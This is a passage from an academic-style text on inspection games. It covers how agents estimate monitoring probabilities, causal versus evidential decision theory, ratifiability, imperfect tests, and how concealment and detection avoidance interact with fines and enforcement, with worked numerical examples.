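A taxpayer often cannot learn the audit rate, and a tram passenger cannot look up how many ticket inspectors are working on a given night. Such an agent does not see q and may have no reason to think that the observer has reached an equilibrium. A modeller can then use the agent's beliefs about the observer.

The hard part for the agent is estimating q, because the choice is easy once it has an estimate. Suppose the agent in the running example thinks that q is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.55. Violating is worth +8 if q is 0.05 and −12 if it is 0.55, for an average of −2, the same as if q were known to be 0.30. A risk-neutral agent facing one choice therefore needs only its average estimate of q, and violates if that is below 0.25. Risk aversion lowers the threshold, to about 0.23 for an agent with square-root utility and a wealth of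 90, but the agent still needs only the average.

### Does the observer's rationality limit the estimate?

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, applied ordinary decision theory to games. They argued that a player should assign a subjective probability to each of the opponent's possible moves and then maximise expected utility. Isaac Levi, summarising their position in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, stresses that no standard of rationality dictates those probabilities, and that whether the opponent is rational and what they want and believe are empirical questions. Two players can each follow Kadane and Larkey's advice without reaching a Nash equilibrium.

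On this view, an agent whose evidence points to a q of 0.10 should violate, whatever an inspection costs the observer. The view also changes which features of a game are important. Kadane and Larkey found that the number of players mattered less than in conventional game theory, and that whether the game was played once or repeatedly mattered more, since a player who has met the opponent before has data on how that opponent behaves.

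Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that this approach discards the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. An agent who is sure that q is 0.10 will violate. An observer who can work this out will inspect every time, so an agent who thinks the observer can do so can't keep believing that q is 0.10. If each side can work out the other's estimate, 0.25 is the only value of q the agent can keep believing in. Harsanyi added that equilibrium analysis can still help players form reasonable expectations when they doubt that the others are fully rational.

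Rationality alone excludes less than this argument suggests. An agent could believe that the observer will not inspect because the observer expects compliance. In the agent's view, the observer expects compliance because it thinks the agent fears an inspection, and it thinks this because it believes the agent thinks the observer expects a violation. Each choice in this chain is a best response, and the same reasoning can repeat forever. Agents who are certain that the observer is rational can therefore still hold any estimate of q from 0 to 1.

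The missing assumption is that both sides start from the same probabilities. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, explains its role in a 1987 argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann. If players share initial probabilities and it is common knowledge that they will all maximise expected utility, they are in a correlated equilibrium. In the running example, the only correlated equilibrium is the mixed one, with q at 0.25 and v at 0.20. Without shared probabilities, each player's plan is optimal only by that player's own beliefs.

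Harsanyi's case is therefore strongest for an agent and observer with long experience of the same system, and weak for a taxpayer and a tax office with very different information. Even where his argument succeeds, it gives the agent an estimate at which complying and violating are equally good. In *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts*, a 1983 sequel, Kadane and Larkey argued that researchers often confuse advice on how to play with predictions of how people play. The mixed equilibrium might predict the behaviour of a city's drivers quite well but be of little use to a driver who has just moved there.

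### Adversarial risk analysis

Kadane and Larkey left players to find their own probabilities. Roger Myerson argued in 1991 that this might be impossible, an objection Banks quotes in the lecture slides *Adversarial Risk Analysis*. To predict the observer, the agent tries to imagine the observer's problem. But the observer's best choice depends on its estimate of what the agent will do, which is what the agent was trying to decide. Myerson concluded that the agent would have to solve both sides' problems at once, as in game theory.

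*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) develops a method that accounts for the opponent's reasoning without requiring an equilibrium. The analyst, who advises only one side, writes down the opponent's decision problem, puts probability distributions on everything unknown in it, and solves it many times with values drawn from those distributions. The analyst then estimates the probability of each action as the share of draws in which the opponent picks it.

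In the running example, suppose the agent knows that a catch is worth 10 to the observer but not what an inspection costs. The agent thinks the cost could be anywhere from 1 to 3 and the observer's estimate of v anywhere from 0 to 0.25, with all values in each range equally likely. The observer inspects when 10 times its estimate of v exceeds its cost, which happens with probability 0.225. At q = 0.225, violating is worth +1 to the agent, so it violates.

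The observer might not calculate. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, use the term "concept uncertainty" for doubt about how the opponent decides, as distinct from doubt about the opponent's aims and information and from chance in the outcome. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the observer just follows a roster and inspects 40 percent of the time. Its estimate of the inspection probability becomes 0.8 × 0.225 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.26. Violating is now worth −0.4, so the agent complies. Since small changes in the assumptions can reverse the choice, an analyst should vary them before giving advice. In an example by Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, a simulation of 1,000 attackers gives one defence an expected utility of 77 and the other 15. With a gap that wide, errors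 in the assumptions are less likely to change which defence is better.

Myerson's regress returns when the analyst asks where the observer's estimate of v comes from. The analyst can model the observer's model of the agent, then the agent's model of the observer inside that, and so on. Rios and colleagues stop at the level where the analyst has no further information and use a deliberately vague distribution. This ends the regress in practice, but a critic can fairly object that the answer then depends partly on a distribution chosen for lack of information.

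Past behaviour can replace some of this modelling. Banks and colleagues describe one standard method, in which the analyst expresses the initial belief as a number of imaginary past observations and then adds the real ones. If a passenger's initial belief is equivalent to one inspection in four trips, and the passenger then meets one inspector in twelve more trips, the new estimate of q is (1 + 1)/(4 + 12) = 0.125.

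Analysts usually apply the method on the observer's side, for example to protect ships from pirates. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) applies it to organisations threatened by their own staff, and rejects as unrealistic the usual assumption that each side knows the other's initial beliefs. By its count, the employer's analyst needs four distributions in a simultaneous game between an employer and four employees, while a full game-theoretic treatment needs twenty.

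An observer can't always replace an unknown quantity with its average, as the agent can with q. Suppose a committed observer knows only that the agent's gain is between 5 and 15. If the observer uses the average gain of 10 and announces a q of 0.25, half the possible agents still violate, and the observer's expected payoff is −9.25. Announcing 0.375 deters even an agent with a gain of 15 and raises the observer's expected payoff to −0.75. Banks and colleagues show that when the defender moves first and the attacker sees the move, adversarial risk analysis and game theory with incomplete information give the same answer. When the two sides move at the same time, the answers can differ.

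### Reasoning in levels

One way to end the regress is to assume that people reason only a few steps ahead. In level-k models, a level-0 player does not think about the other side. A level-1 player gives the best response to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player to a level-1 opponent, and so on. In the running example, if level-0 players on both sides toss a coin, the levels are as follows.

| Level | Agent | Observer |
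|---|---|---|
| 0 | violates half the time | inspects half the time |
| 1 | complies | inspects |
| 2 | complies | does not inspect |
| 3 | violates | does not inspect |
| 4 | violates | inspects |
| 5 | complies | inspects |

The level-1 agent expects an inspection half the time, which makes violating worth −10, so it complies. The level-2 observer expects compliance and doesn't inspect, to save the cost. The level-3 agent expects no inspection and violates, the level-4 observer inspects, and the level-5 agent complies. Level 5 is the same as level 1, so the pattern repeats every four levels and further reasoning never settles on one answer.

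According to Banks and colleagues, studies find that people rarely reason beyond level 2 except in highly structured games such as chess. That would limit the prediction to the first rows of the table, where agents comply. But those rows depend on how unthinking (level-0) players behave. If level-0 observers inspect 10 percent of the time and level-0 agents violate 10 percent of the time, agents at levels 1 and 2 both violate. A modeller therefore needs evidence about both habitual behaviour and how far people reason.

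The effect of a larger fine also depends on the agent's level. Suppose level-0 observers inspect 20 percent of the time and the penalty doubles from 40 to 80. The level-1 agent, who used to violate, now complies. The level-2 observer foresees this and stops inspecting, so the level-3 agent, who used to comply, now violates. Tsebelis argued that heavier penalties lead the police to relax, and here that effect arises from what each player expects the other to do, before anyone has changed their behaviour.

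*Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis* combines level-k reasoning with caution, for players who can bound an unknown quantity but can't assign probabilities to its possible values. An agent who knows only that q lies between 0.10 and 0.40, and prepares for the worst, treats q as 0.40 and complies.

### An observer who predicts the agent

So far, the agent's own choice has given it no information about whether the observer will inspect. That changes if the observer is good at predicting the agent. Suppose an employer knows its staff so well that it inspects with probability 0.9 if an employee will violate and 0.1 if the employee will comply. The employer decides whether to inspect before the employee acts, so the act cannot affect that decision.

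Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given the act, as in Jeffrey's theory. Violating is worth 0.9 × (−30) + 0.1 × 10 = −26 and complying is worth 0, so the employee should comply.

Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it can bring about. It weights the act's outcomes by the overall probability of each state that the agent cannot influence, as Savage's theory does when the states are suitably chosen. Here the states are "inspection" and "no inspection", and the expected value of violating is 10 − 40q, where q is the employee's current estimate of the probability of inspection. That estimate depends on what the employee expects to do.

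| The employee is sure it will | Estimate of q | Value of violating | Value of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| comply | 0.10 | +6 | 0 |
| violate | 0.90 | −26 | 0 |

Whichever act the employee settles on, the other looks better.

The two theories also disagree about Newcomb's paradox. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, while causal decision theory recommends taking both. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, says that most decision theorists would take both. Plommer contrasts the paradox with a game show in which the host watches the contestant and hands over $100 only if the contestant leaves a $10 prize. In the game show, the choice does cause the payment, so both theories recommend leaving the $10.

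Defenders of the evidential view can point out that employees who comply average 0, while those who violate average −26. Causal theorists reply that this compares people in different situations, since those who complied were mostly not going to be inspected and would have gained 6 on average by violating. In Newcomb's paradox, the causal recommendation at least stays the same, because a person who is sure of taking both boxes still does better by taking both. For the employee, the recommendation changes with what they expect to do.

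Gibbard and Harper (1978) illustrate this instability with an old story in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Suppose the man knows that Death's appointment book is based on very reliable predictions. If he expects to go to Aleppo, he has reason to think Death will be there and to prefer Damascus, but once he plans to stay in Damascus, Aleppo looks safer.

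### Ratifiability

Jeffrey introduced ratifiability in 1983 to deal with cases in which an act is evidence of something it does not cause. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the probabilities the agent would have after finally deciding to do it. In Skyrms's notation, U(B | A) is the causal expected utility of act B for an agent who is certain of doing A, and A is ratifiable if

U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every available act B.

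In the employee's case, U(comply | comply) is 0 but U(violate | comply) is 6, so complying is not ratifiable. Violating is not ratifiable either, because U(violate | violate) is −26 but U(comply | violate) is 0.

Jeffrey had hoped for a theory without causal notions, but Skyrms points out that the definition of ratifiability requires the modeller to separate acts from states that the acts can't influence, as Savage did. A modeller who has done so can find the best act by Savage's calculation, so Skyrms sees the main value of ratifiability in its connection with equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium also requires that no player, knowing what they are about to do, would prefer something else.

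Skyrms also shows that an agent who knows it will maximise expected utility, and knows how it would break any tie, must be sure of choosing a ratifiable act. The employee has no ratifiable act, so it cannot know both of these things about itself.

### Where deliberation settles

The philosopher Andy Egan argued in 2007 that such cases refute causal decision theory. In one of his examples, Mary is thinking of shooting a rival. She is a good shot and does not expect to shoot, but most people who do shoot have a brain lesion that makes them miss. Given her initial beliefs, shooting has the higher causal expected utility, but Egan finds it plainly irrational. The employee's problem has the same structure, with one safe act and one that goes badly for most people who choose it. An employee who starts out confident of complying puts q near 0.10, so causal decision theory seems to recommend violating.

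Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, replies that this applies the theory's earlier advice after the employee's beliefs have changed. Violating was the better act while the employee expected to comply. Once the employee leans towards violating, q looks higher, and the same theory favours complying. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, adds that agents should act on their evaluations only after considering all the available evidence about what their acts would cause, including evidence from their own inclinations. *Intentions and instability* offers a different defence, arguing that Egan's objection fails if the options people choose between are intentions.

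Skyrms had modelled this kind of deliberation as a process in time. The agent keeps an estimate, v, of how likely it is to violate. It raises v when violating looks better than complying and lowers v when violating looks worse. For the employee, q = 0.1 + 0.8v, so violating is worth 6 − 32v. Suppose the employee starts at v = 0.50 and moves v by one percentage point for each unit of difference in value. Violating is initially worth −10, so v falls to 0.40, then to 0.33 and 0.29, and settles at 0.1875. An employee who moves v by four points per unit overshoots to 0.10, returns to 0.21, and also settles at 0.1875. At that value, q is 0.25 and both acts are worth 0, so the employee has no reason to change its beliefs further.

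In Death in Damascus, the same process leads to a probability of one half for each city. When the two options are not symmetric, the agent can end up favouring one. In a case that Skyrms describes, a demon who always predicts correctly can make the agent lose 50 for one act and 100 for another. The only steady beliefs give the first act a probability of two thirds and the second one third.

The employee's resting point depends on what stays fixed during deliberation. The calculation above keeps the observer's accuracy at 0.9 and 0.1, which Joyce calls free updating. The alternative, constrained updating, fixes how likely the agent is to violate in each state. An employee who starts at v = 0.50 gives itself a 90 percent chance of violating if an inspection is coming and a 10 percent chance if not. With these chances fixed, deliberation still ends at q = 0.25, but v is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1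 = 0.30. Constrained updating suits the lesion case, because the lesion partly causes people to shoot. Free updating suits the employee's case better, because an inspection the employee does not know about can't make it violate.

### Objections to deciding at random

The employee might try to turn its resting point into a decision by using a random device that selects a violation with probability 0.1875. Plommer shows that whether such a mixed decision succeeds depends on what the observer can foresee.

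If the observer foresees only the device's probabilities, it inspects 25 percent of the time whatever the device selects. Complying, violating and using the device are then all worth 0, and the mixed decision is ratifiable. An evidential decision theorist could do slightly better against this observer by setting the device at 0.094, which would lower q to 0.175 and give the employee an average of about +0.28.

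If the observer foresees the act itself, letting the device choose doesn't protect the employee. The observer still inspects 90 percent of the violations the device selects, so the mixed decision is worth 0.1875 × (−26), or about −4.9. An employee who had settled on it would put q at 0.25 and prefer either definite act to the mixed decision, since both acts look worth 0. Plommer argues that Frank Arntzenius, who had defended a version of causal decision theory based on mixed decisions, wrongly averaged the values of the two acts as if the device and the prediction were independent.

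Randomising also faces practical objections. The observer may punish it, as in a variant by Paul Weirich in which Death finds any man who tosses a coin. The agent may also ignore the result of the randomising device. If the device selects a violation, an employee has new evidence that an inspection is coming, and so has a reason to back out.

Joyce avoids most of these problems by not treating the resting point as a decision to randomise. The probability of 0.1875 measures how strongly the employee leans towards violating after considering everything, and the employee may then pick either act. It may well regret its choice, but Joyce does not count that as a sign of irrationality when no act is ratifiable. Plommer tentatively accepts this account. It answers Egan but gives the employee very little guidance, since only evidential decision theory gives a definite recommendation.

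### Comparison with the inspection game

The employee's resting point looks much like the mixed equilibrium of the inspection game. The table compares the two, assuming that employees violate as often as they expect to and that the observer foresees the act itself.

| | Inspection game | Predicting observer |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring probability | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Violation probability | 0.20 | 0.1875 |
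| Chance that a violator is inspected | 25% | 90% |
| Inspections that find a violation | 20% | 67.5% |
| Agent's average payoff | 0 | −4.9 |
| Violation probability if the penalty doubles | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The monitoring probabilities agree because the agent is indifferent in both models, which happens at q = g/f. The violation probabilities are close only by coincidence. In the inspection game, v depends on the observer's payoffs. With the predicting observer, v is the self-estimate at which the agent expects an inspection 25 percent of the time, and it does not depend on the observer's costs.

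A heavier penalty therefore reduces violations. Doubling it lowers the indifference point to q = 0.125, which the employee reaches at v = 0.03. At a penalty of 100 or more, complying becomes ratifiable, because even a compliant employee's 10 percent chance of inspection is enough to deter a violation. Payoff irrelevance fails because the observer keeps to its rule instead of inspecting less as violations become rarer.

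The rule can be in the observer's interests. Suppose the observer's forecasts are right nine times in ten and it inspects exactly when it forecasts a violation. At v = 0.1875, an inspection after such a forecast is worth 6.75 on average and costs 2, while one after a forecast of compliance would be worth only 0.25. After the penalty doubles, an inspection following a forecast of violation is still worth 2.25, slightly more than it costs.

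The game and the employee's decision also differ in whose beliefs the probabilities are. On Aumann's reading of a mixed equilibrium, which Joyce uses as a model for his own, 0.25 is the agent's belief about the observer and 0.20 is the observer's belief about the agent. For the employee, both figures are its own beliefs, one about the observer and one about itself. Joyce notes the obvious problem with the analogy, that deliberation involves no second player whose incentives could keep the agent's probability from changing.

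### When to rely on beliefs, and how mistakes appear

A belief-based model works better for a decision that comes up once or under a new rule, before either side has learned the other's habits. It also suits cases where an adviser works for one side, or where the observer follows a routine or has unknown aims. Analysts who expect the other side to be partly calculating can combine this model with a game. *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*, a response to the dispute between Kadane, Larkey and Harsanyi, proposed models in which both rational analysis and other factors influence competitors.

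The model is less suited to forecasting the effect of a policy. An analyst who doubles the fine in the model but leaves the agent's estimate of q unchanged repeats the mistake Tsebelis described, because agents may come to expect fewer patrols. A forecast also needs a model of how beliefs respond to the change.

A model based on the agent's beliefs can also fit any behaviour if the modeller infers those beliefs from the act. An estimated 0.24 chance of being monitored would explain a violation and 0.26 would explain compliance, so the model cannot predict which will occur.

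An agent's underestimate of q is easier to detect than an overestimate. If the agent estimates q at 0.15 when the true figure is 0.30, it violates expecting to gain 4 on average but loses 2, and inspections catch it twice as often as it expected. If it estimates q at 0.40 when the true figure is 0.10, it complies and gets the 0 it expected. It misses an average gain of 6, but nothing reveals the error unless compliant agents can see how often the observer looks.

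A modeller can also be wrong about whether the observer predicts the agent. A higher inspection rate among violators means the observer either anticipates violations or reacts to traces of them. Scheduling records can help distinguish the two, because an inspection planned before a violation cannot be a reaction to its traces.

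## Adding test errors and concealment

Most of the models so far assume perfect inspections, but real inspections make errors. The false-alarm rate, α, is the probability that an inspection of a compliant agent leads to an accusation. The miss rate, β, is the probability that an inspection fails to detect a violation.

Suppose α is 0.1 and β is 0.2, and that anyone the observer accuses pays the penalty of 40. An inspection then leads to a penalty for 80 percent of violators and 10 percent of compliant agents, a difference of 70 percentage points. The deterrence condition becomes 10 ≤ 40 × 0.7 × q, so q must be at least 0.357 instead of 0.25. Misses alone would raise the threshold to 0.3125. False alarms raise it further because an agent who complies may still be penalized.

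A good appeals procedure recovers some of this loss. If wrongly accused agents can clear their names with a payoff loss of 10, the threshold falls to 10/31 = 0.323. Avenhaus similarly assumes that a false alarm harms the agent less than a detected violation does.

### A hypothesis that the agent chooses

Deciding whether to accuse an agent resembles a statistical hypothesis test. The observer starts from the hypothesis that the agent complied, takes a measurement, and rejects the hypothesis if the result would be too unusual for a compliant agent. Avenhaus and colleagues build their general framework for inspection games on such a test. The test becomes a game because an agent who wants to hide a violation can manipulate the data.

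Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, stress that the hypotheses being tested, "complied" and "violated", are the agent's strategic choices, whereas a standard test treats its hypotheses as facts of nature. For the same reason, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish inspection games from quality control, where faulty products do not respond to the test.

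The agent also chooses how to violate, which affects what the observer measures. Suppose a fuel distributor owes duty on its sales, and an inspector compares its stock with its books every half-year. Innocent measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1,000 litres and are independent between half-years. The distributor can gain 10 by selling 3,000 litres off the books. The inspector will accept a 10 percent chance of a false alarm over the year and considers two tests.

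| Rule for raising an alarm | Miss rate if the firm takes 3,000 litres at once | Miss rate if it takes 1,500 litres twice |
|---|---|---|
| Either half-year is short by more than 1,630 litres | 8% | 31% |
| The year's total is short by more than 1,810 litres | 20% | 20% |

An inspector who expected a single large theft would choose the first test and calculate that q = 0.305 is enough to deter the firm. But at that q, the firm would gain 2.7 more by splitting the theft than by complying. The second test is safer because its miss rate does not depend on how the theft is timed. It is also the most powerful test against an even split, so no other test with the same false-alarm rate can guarantee fewer misses.

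Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, give a general procedure for an observer who announces the test in advance. For each false-alarm rate, the observer works out the agent's best way of violating under each possible test, then picks the test with the lowest miss rate against that violation. The observer then chooses the false-alarm rate that makes the agent indifferent between complying and violating. This version assumes the payoffs do not depend on when the alarm comes.

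### Why a harsher test can deter less

The inspector can also change the threshold for the year's total. A lower threshold catches more violators but accuses more honest firms. In the next table, each false accusation costs the observer 10 in appeals and compensation. The second-to-last column gives the cost per firm when the observer commits to full deterrence. The last column gives the probability of a violation when the observer makes no commitment, keeps the same threshold and decides only whether to inspect.

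| Threshold (litres) | False alarms | Misses | q needed to deter | Cost with commitment | v without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,300 | 1% | 58% | 0.61 | 1.28 | 0.49 |
| 2,300 | 5% | 32% | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| 1,800 | 10% | 20% | 0.36 | 1.07 | 0.33 |
| 1,500 | 14% | 14% | 0.35 | 1.21 | 0.34 |
| 700 | 30% | 6% | 0.39 | 1.94 | 0.40 |

Lowering the threshold from 1,800 to 700 litres catches an extra 14 percent of violators but also accuses an extra 20 percent of honest firms. At q = 0.357, violating is then worth 0.8 more than complying, so the test no longer deters violations. Lowering the threshold helps deterrence only while it raises the catch rate by more than the false-alarm rate, which in this example is down to 1,500 litres. A committed observer whose payoff falls with each false accusation should stop lowering it sooner, at around 2,300 litres.

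In the simultaneous game, the observer is indifferent when the value of catches equals the cost of inspections and false accusations. With the 1,800-litre threshold, this gives 8v = 2 + (1 − v), so v is one third. The penalty does not appear in this equation, so payoff irrelevance still holds.

False alarms can prevent full compliance even when inspections are free. In a model of treaty verification, Avenhaus finds that the inspected party complies if there are no false alarms and the miss rate is low enough. Once false alarms are possible, the inspector would rather not inspect a party that always complies, so some violations remain. With the payoffs used here and free inspections, v would be one ninth. Avenhaus proposes that the inspector inspect every time and announce a false-alarm rate just high enough to deter violations. For the fuel distributor, a threshold of about 3,900 litres would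 be enough. Every firm would face the test, which would miss nearly three quarters of violations but accuse only 0.3 percent of honest firms.

### Doping tests

In the models so far, an alarm automatically leads to a penalty. In Kirstein's *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Monitoring* (2009), the enforcer decides whether to punish after seeing a test result. An athlete chooses whether to dope, and a free but imperfect test then comes back positive or negative. The enforcer gains from punishing a doper and loses from punishing a clean athlete. If all athletes were clean, every positive result would be a false alarm, so a rational enforcer would ignore it. But athletes who expected the enforcer to ignore positive results would dope.

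Kirstein finds three equilibria. The table gives them for a doping gain of 10, a penalty of 40, the error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, and an enforcer who gains 10 from a correct punishment and loses 10 from a wrong one.

| Equilibrium | Athletes who dope | Positive tests punished | Negative tests punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 11% | 36% | 0% |
| Draconian | 82% | 100% | 64% |
| Tyrannic | 100% | 100% | 100% |

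In the lenient equilibrium, a positive result is equally likely to come from a doper or a clean athlete, so the enforcer is willing to punish only some athletes who test positive. Doubling the penalty halves the share of positives it punishes, to 18 percent, and leaves doping at 11 percent. In the draconian equilibrium, doubling the penalty also leaves doping unchanged, but the enforcer punishes more of the athletes who test negative. Halving the false-alarm rate reduces doping from 11 to 6 percent in the lenient equilibrium but slightly increases it in the draconian one.

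Kirstein concludes that an imperfect test can never deter doping completely and that even very small errors may sharply reduce compliance. The effect of small errors depends on which equilibrium occurs. If both error rates are 1 percent, only 1 percent of athletes dope in the lenient equilibrium, but 99 percent do in the draconian one. A rule against punishing anyone who tests negative would leave only the lenient equilibrium. If the rules also required the enforcer to punish every positive result, all athletes would comply, although one in ten clean athletes would still be punished. Incomplete deterrence therefore depends on the enforcer's lack of commitment as well as on the test's errors.

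### Paying to be harder to catch

Agents can also make misses more likely. Return to the running example without test errors, and suppose the agent can pay 3 to halve the probability of detection. The payoffs are

open violation: 10 − 40q

hidden violation: 10 − 3 − 40 × q/2 = 7 − 20q.

At the old threshold of q = 0.25, an open violation is worth 0 and a hidden one is worth +2, so q has to rise to 7/20 = 0.35 to deter both. A committed observer can still achieve full compliance, but inspections now cost it 0.70 per agent instead of 0.50.

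In the simultaneous game, q also rises to 0.35, since it must make the agent indifferent between complying and hiding a violation. The agent never violates openly, because that would be worth −4. An inspection now catches only half of violations, so its expected value is 5v. The observer is indifferent when 5v = 2, so v rises from 0.20 to 0.40. The observer's payoff falls from −4 to −8. Concealment therefore increases both monitoring and violations, which an analyst could easily misread as evidence that monitoring does not work.

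Concealment matters here only if the model deducts less than 5 from the agent's payoff for it. With a larger deduction, an agent who would comply at q = 0.25 gains nothing by hiding.

*Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006) describes the agent as choosing among detection probabilities, each with its own concealment cost. The effective sanction is the lowest available total of expected penalty and concealment cost. At q = 0.25 it is 8, because hiding costs 3 and leaves an expected penalty of 5. Deterrence requires this total, rather than the expected penalty for an open violation, to at least equal the gain.

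Concealment also wastes resources. A fine transfers money from the agent to the state, but the time and money spent on hiding produce nothing. In the simultaneous game, agents spend an average of 0.4 × 3 = 1.20 on concealment, more than the observer's 0.70 on inspections. Sanchirico argues that real concealment costs are also large, noting that an American association of criminal defence lawyers had 12,500 members when the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, had about 4,000 staff. He admits that the comparison is imprecise, and many of those lawyers would never have handled a securities case.

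### Why the highest fine may not be best

A heavier penalty makes escaping it more valuable. In Sanchirico's example, lowering the chance of detection by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to a violator who faces a fine of $100,000, and $2,000 if the fine doubles. In the running example with q fixed at 0.10, the agent violates openly if the fine is below 60, hides the violation if the fine is between 60 and 140, and complies if the fine is above 140. If the agent couldn't hide the violation, a fine of 100 would be enough to make it comply.

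*Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik 1990) used the cost of avoidance to challenge Becker's case for very high fines and rare monitoring. If offenders can pay to reduce their chance of being caught, the highest possible fine is not necessarily best. Suppose drivers can pay 3 for a device that lowers their chance of being caught by two percentage points. Four fifths of drivers gain 10 from speeding, and the rest gain 50. Speeding causes harm of 20, so society wants to deter only the first group and sets q just high enough to deter them.

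| Fine | q | Inspection cost per driver | Spending on devices per driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 149 | 0.067 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 0.0375 | 0.075 | 0.60 | 0.675 |

Becker's argument holds for fines up to 149, and each increase saves money. Above 150, the device pays for itself, and all the drivers who still speed buy one. They would have no reason to buy it if the state could identify them and exempt them from the fine. Malik finds that when the state does not want to deter every offence, avoidance costs give it a reason to screen offenders in this way.

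The result depends on how avoidance works. According to Sanchirico, Malik assumes that enforcement policy does not affect how productive avoidance is, as with a device that always cuts the chance of being caught by two percentage points. If the device instead halved that chance, its value would depend only on q × f. The drivers who gain 50 would then buy it at every fine in the table, and the highest fine would again be cheapest.

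### When heavier fines lead to more offences

Nussim and Tabbach (2009) show in *Deterrence and avoidance* that more punishment or enforcement can increase crime if offenders can avoid detection. This can happen, for example, when the steps an offender has already taken to avoid detection lower the expected punishment for each further offence.

Suppose a driver makes four trips a week and would gain 10, 8, 6 and 4 by speeding on them. With q = 0.125 and a fine of 40, the expected penalty is 5 per trip, so the driver speeds on three. A radar detector that costs 16 a week and prevents 80 percent of catches is not quite worth buying. If the fine rises to 60, the expected penalty without a detector is 7.5 per trip, and the driver would speed on two trips for a net gain of 3. With a detector, the expected penalty is 1.5, and speeding on all four trips yields a net gain of 6 after paying for the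 detector. The higher fine therefore increases speeding from three trips to four. Raising q by half instead would have the same effect.

By contrast, Nussim and Tabbach find that better legal alternatives reduce both crime and avoidance. If a later start to the working day lowered the gain from speeding by 2 on every trip, the driver facing a fine of 60 would speed on one trip and not buy a detector.

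If social welfare includes offenders' gains, more crime is not always worse for society. *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence* (2006) finds that avoidance may increase the number of crimes and yet bring it closer to the social optimum.

### What changes when the observer responds

The examples of heavier fines above hold q fixed or let society set it in advance. The effects they show can disappear in the simultaneous game. When the agent can pay 3 to halve the chance of detection, doubling the fine to 80 lowers q from 0.35 to 0.175. The expected penalty for a hidden violation stays at 7, so agents hide as much as before and v stays at 0.40.

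The same happens with the radar detectors. Suppose each catch is worth 10 to the police, and patrolling all of a driver's trips for a week costs 20. Patrolling would bring in 30 from a driver who speeds on three trips without a detector, but only 8 from one who speeds on four trips with a detector. In equilibrium, 45 percent of drivers have a detector, and the expected penalty without one is about 5.5 per trip, which leaves drivers indifferent about buying one. Raising the fine from 40 to 60 reduces patrols by a third and changes neither speeding nor the number of detectors. The increase in speeding that Nussim and Tabbach's argument predicts could therefore appear soon after a fine rises and fade as the police cut patrols.

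### Punishing the cover-up

Lawmakers often make concealment an offence. In the running example, an extra fine of 16 for anyone caught hiding a violation lowers the value of hiding at q = 0.25 from 2 to 0. But Sanchirico argues that this gives violators a reason to conceal the concealment. If the agent can pay another 1 to escape the extra fine, violating is worth 10 − 4 − 5 = +1. A fine for the second layer of concealment would encourage a third, and so on.

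In theory, the law could punish each layer more heavily than the one below it. Sanchirico doubts that courts could tell the layers apart, and finds that American sentencing guidelines tend to punish higher layers more lightly. He would still keep penalties for cover-ups because they make the original violation less attractive. Here they lower its value from 2 to 1. In the simultaneous game, however, the extra fine reduces only monitoring, from 0.35 to 0.30. Inspections still catch half of violations, so v remains 0.40.

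Sanchirico prefers to make concealment less effective. Investigators can question people without letting them consult notes, which makes an invented story harder to keep consistent. They can also offer leniency to employees who hand over incriminating documents, which encourages them to keep copies of what the firm wants to destroy. This approach remains more effective when the observer responds. If inspections catch 60 percent of hidden violations instead of 50 percent, v falls from 0.40 to 0.33 and q falls to 0.29. Once they catch more than 70 percent, hiding is no longer worthwhile, and v returns to 0.20.

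A tax on concealment can also work. *Controlling Avoidance* (Tabbach and Nussim) compares regulating avoidance in advance, for example through taxes, with punishing it afterwards. It finds that advance regulation, where feasible, reduces the incentive to avoid detection. The agent pays such a tax whether or not the observer catches the violation. In the running example, a tax slightly above 2 raises the cost of hiding above 5, which returns q to 0.25 and v to 0.20. However, a government can tax products such as radar detectors more easily than it can tax lying.

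Violators may also switch to a method of avoidance that the law does not cover. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* shows that deterring one kind of avoidance need not reduce avoidance overall or improve deterrence, and that subsidising some kinds may even be better. When q is fixed and the agent chooses only whether to violate, making one method more expensive cannot make violating more attractive. Doing so can still increase offending when the agent also chooses how much to violate, if the agent switches to a method like the radar detector that keeps the expected penalty for further offences low.

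### Estimating the risk of every act

A modeller should list every act open to the agent, including hidden ones, and estimate the probability of punishment for each before solving the model. Suppose the observer in the running example allows for test errors but not concealment, and sets q at 0.357. The agent can still pay 3 to halve the chance that an inspection finds a violation.

| Act | Gain after concealment cost | Probability of punishment | Expected payoff |
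|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0 | 3.6% | −1.4 |
| Violate openly | 10 | 28.6% | −1.4 |
| Violate and hide it | 7 | 14.3% | +1.3 |

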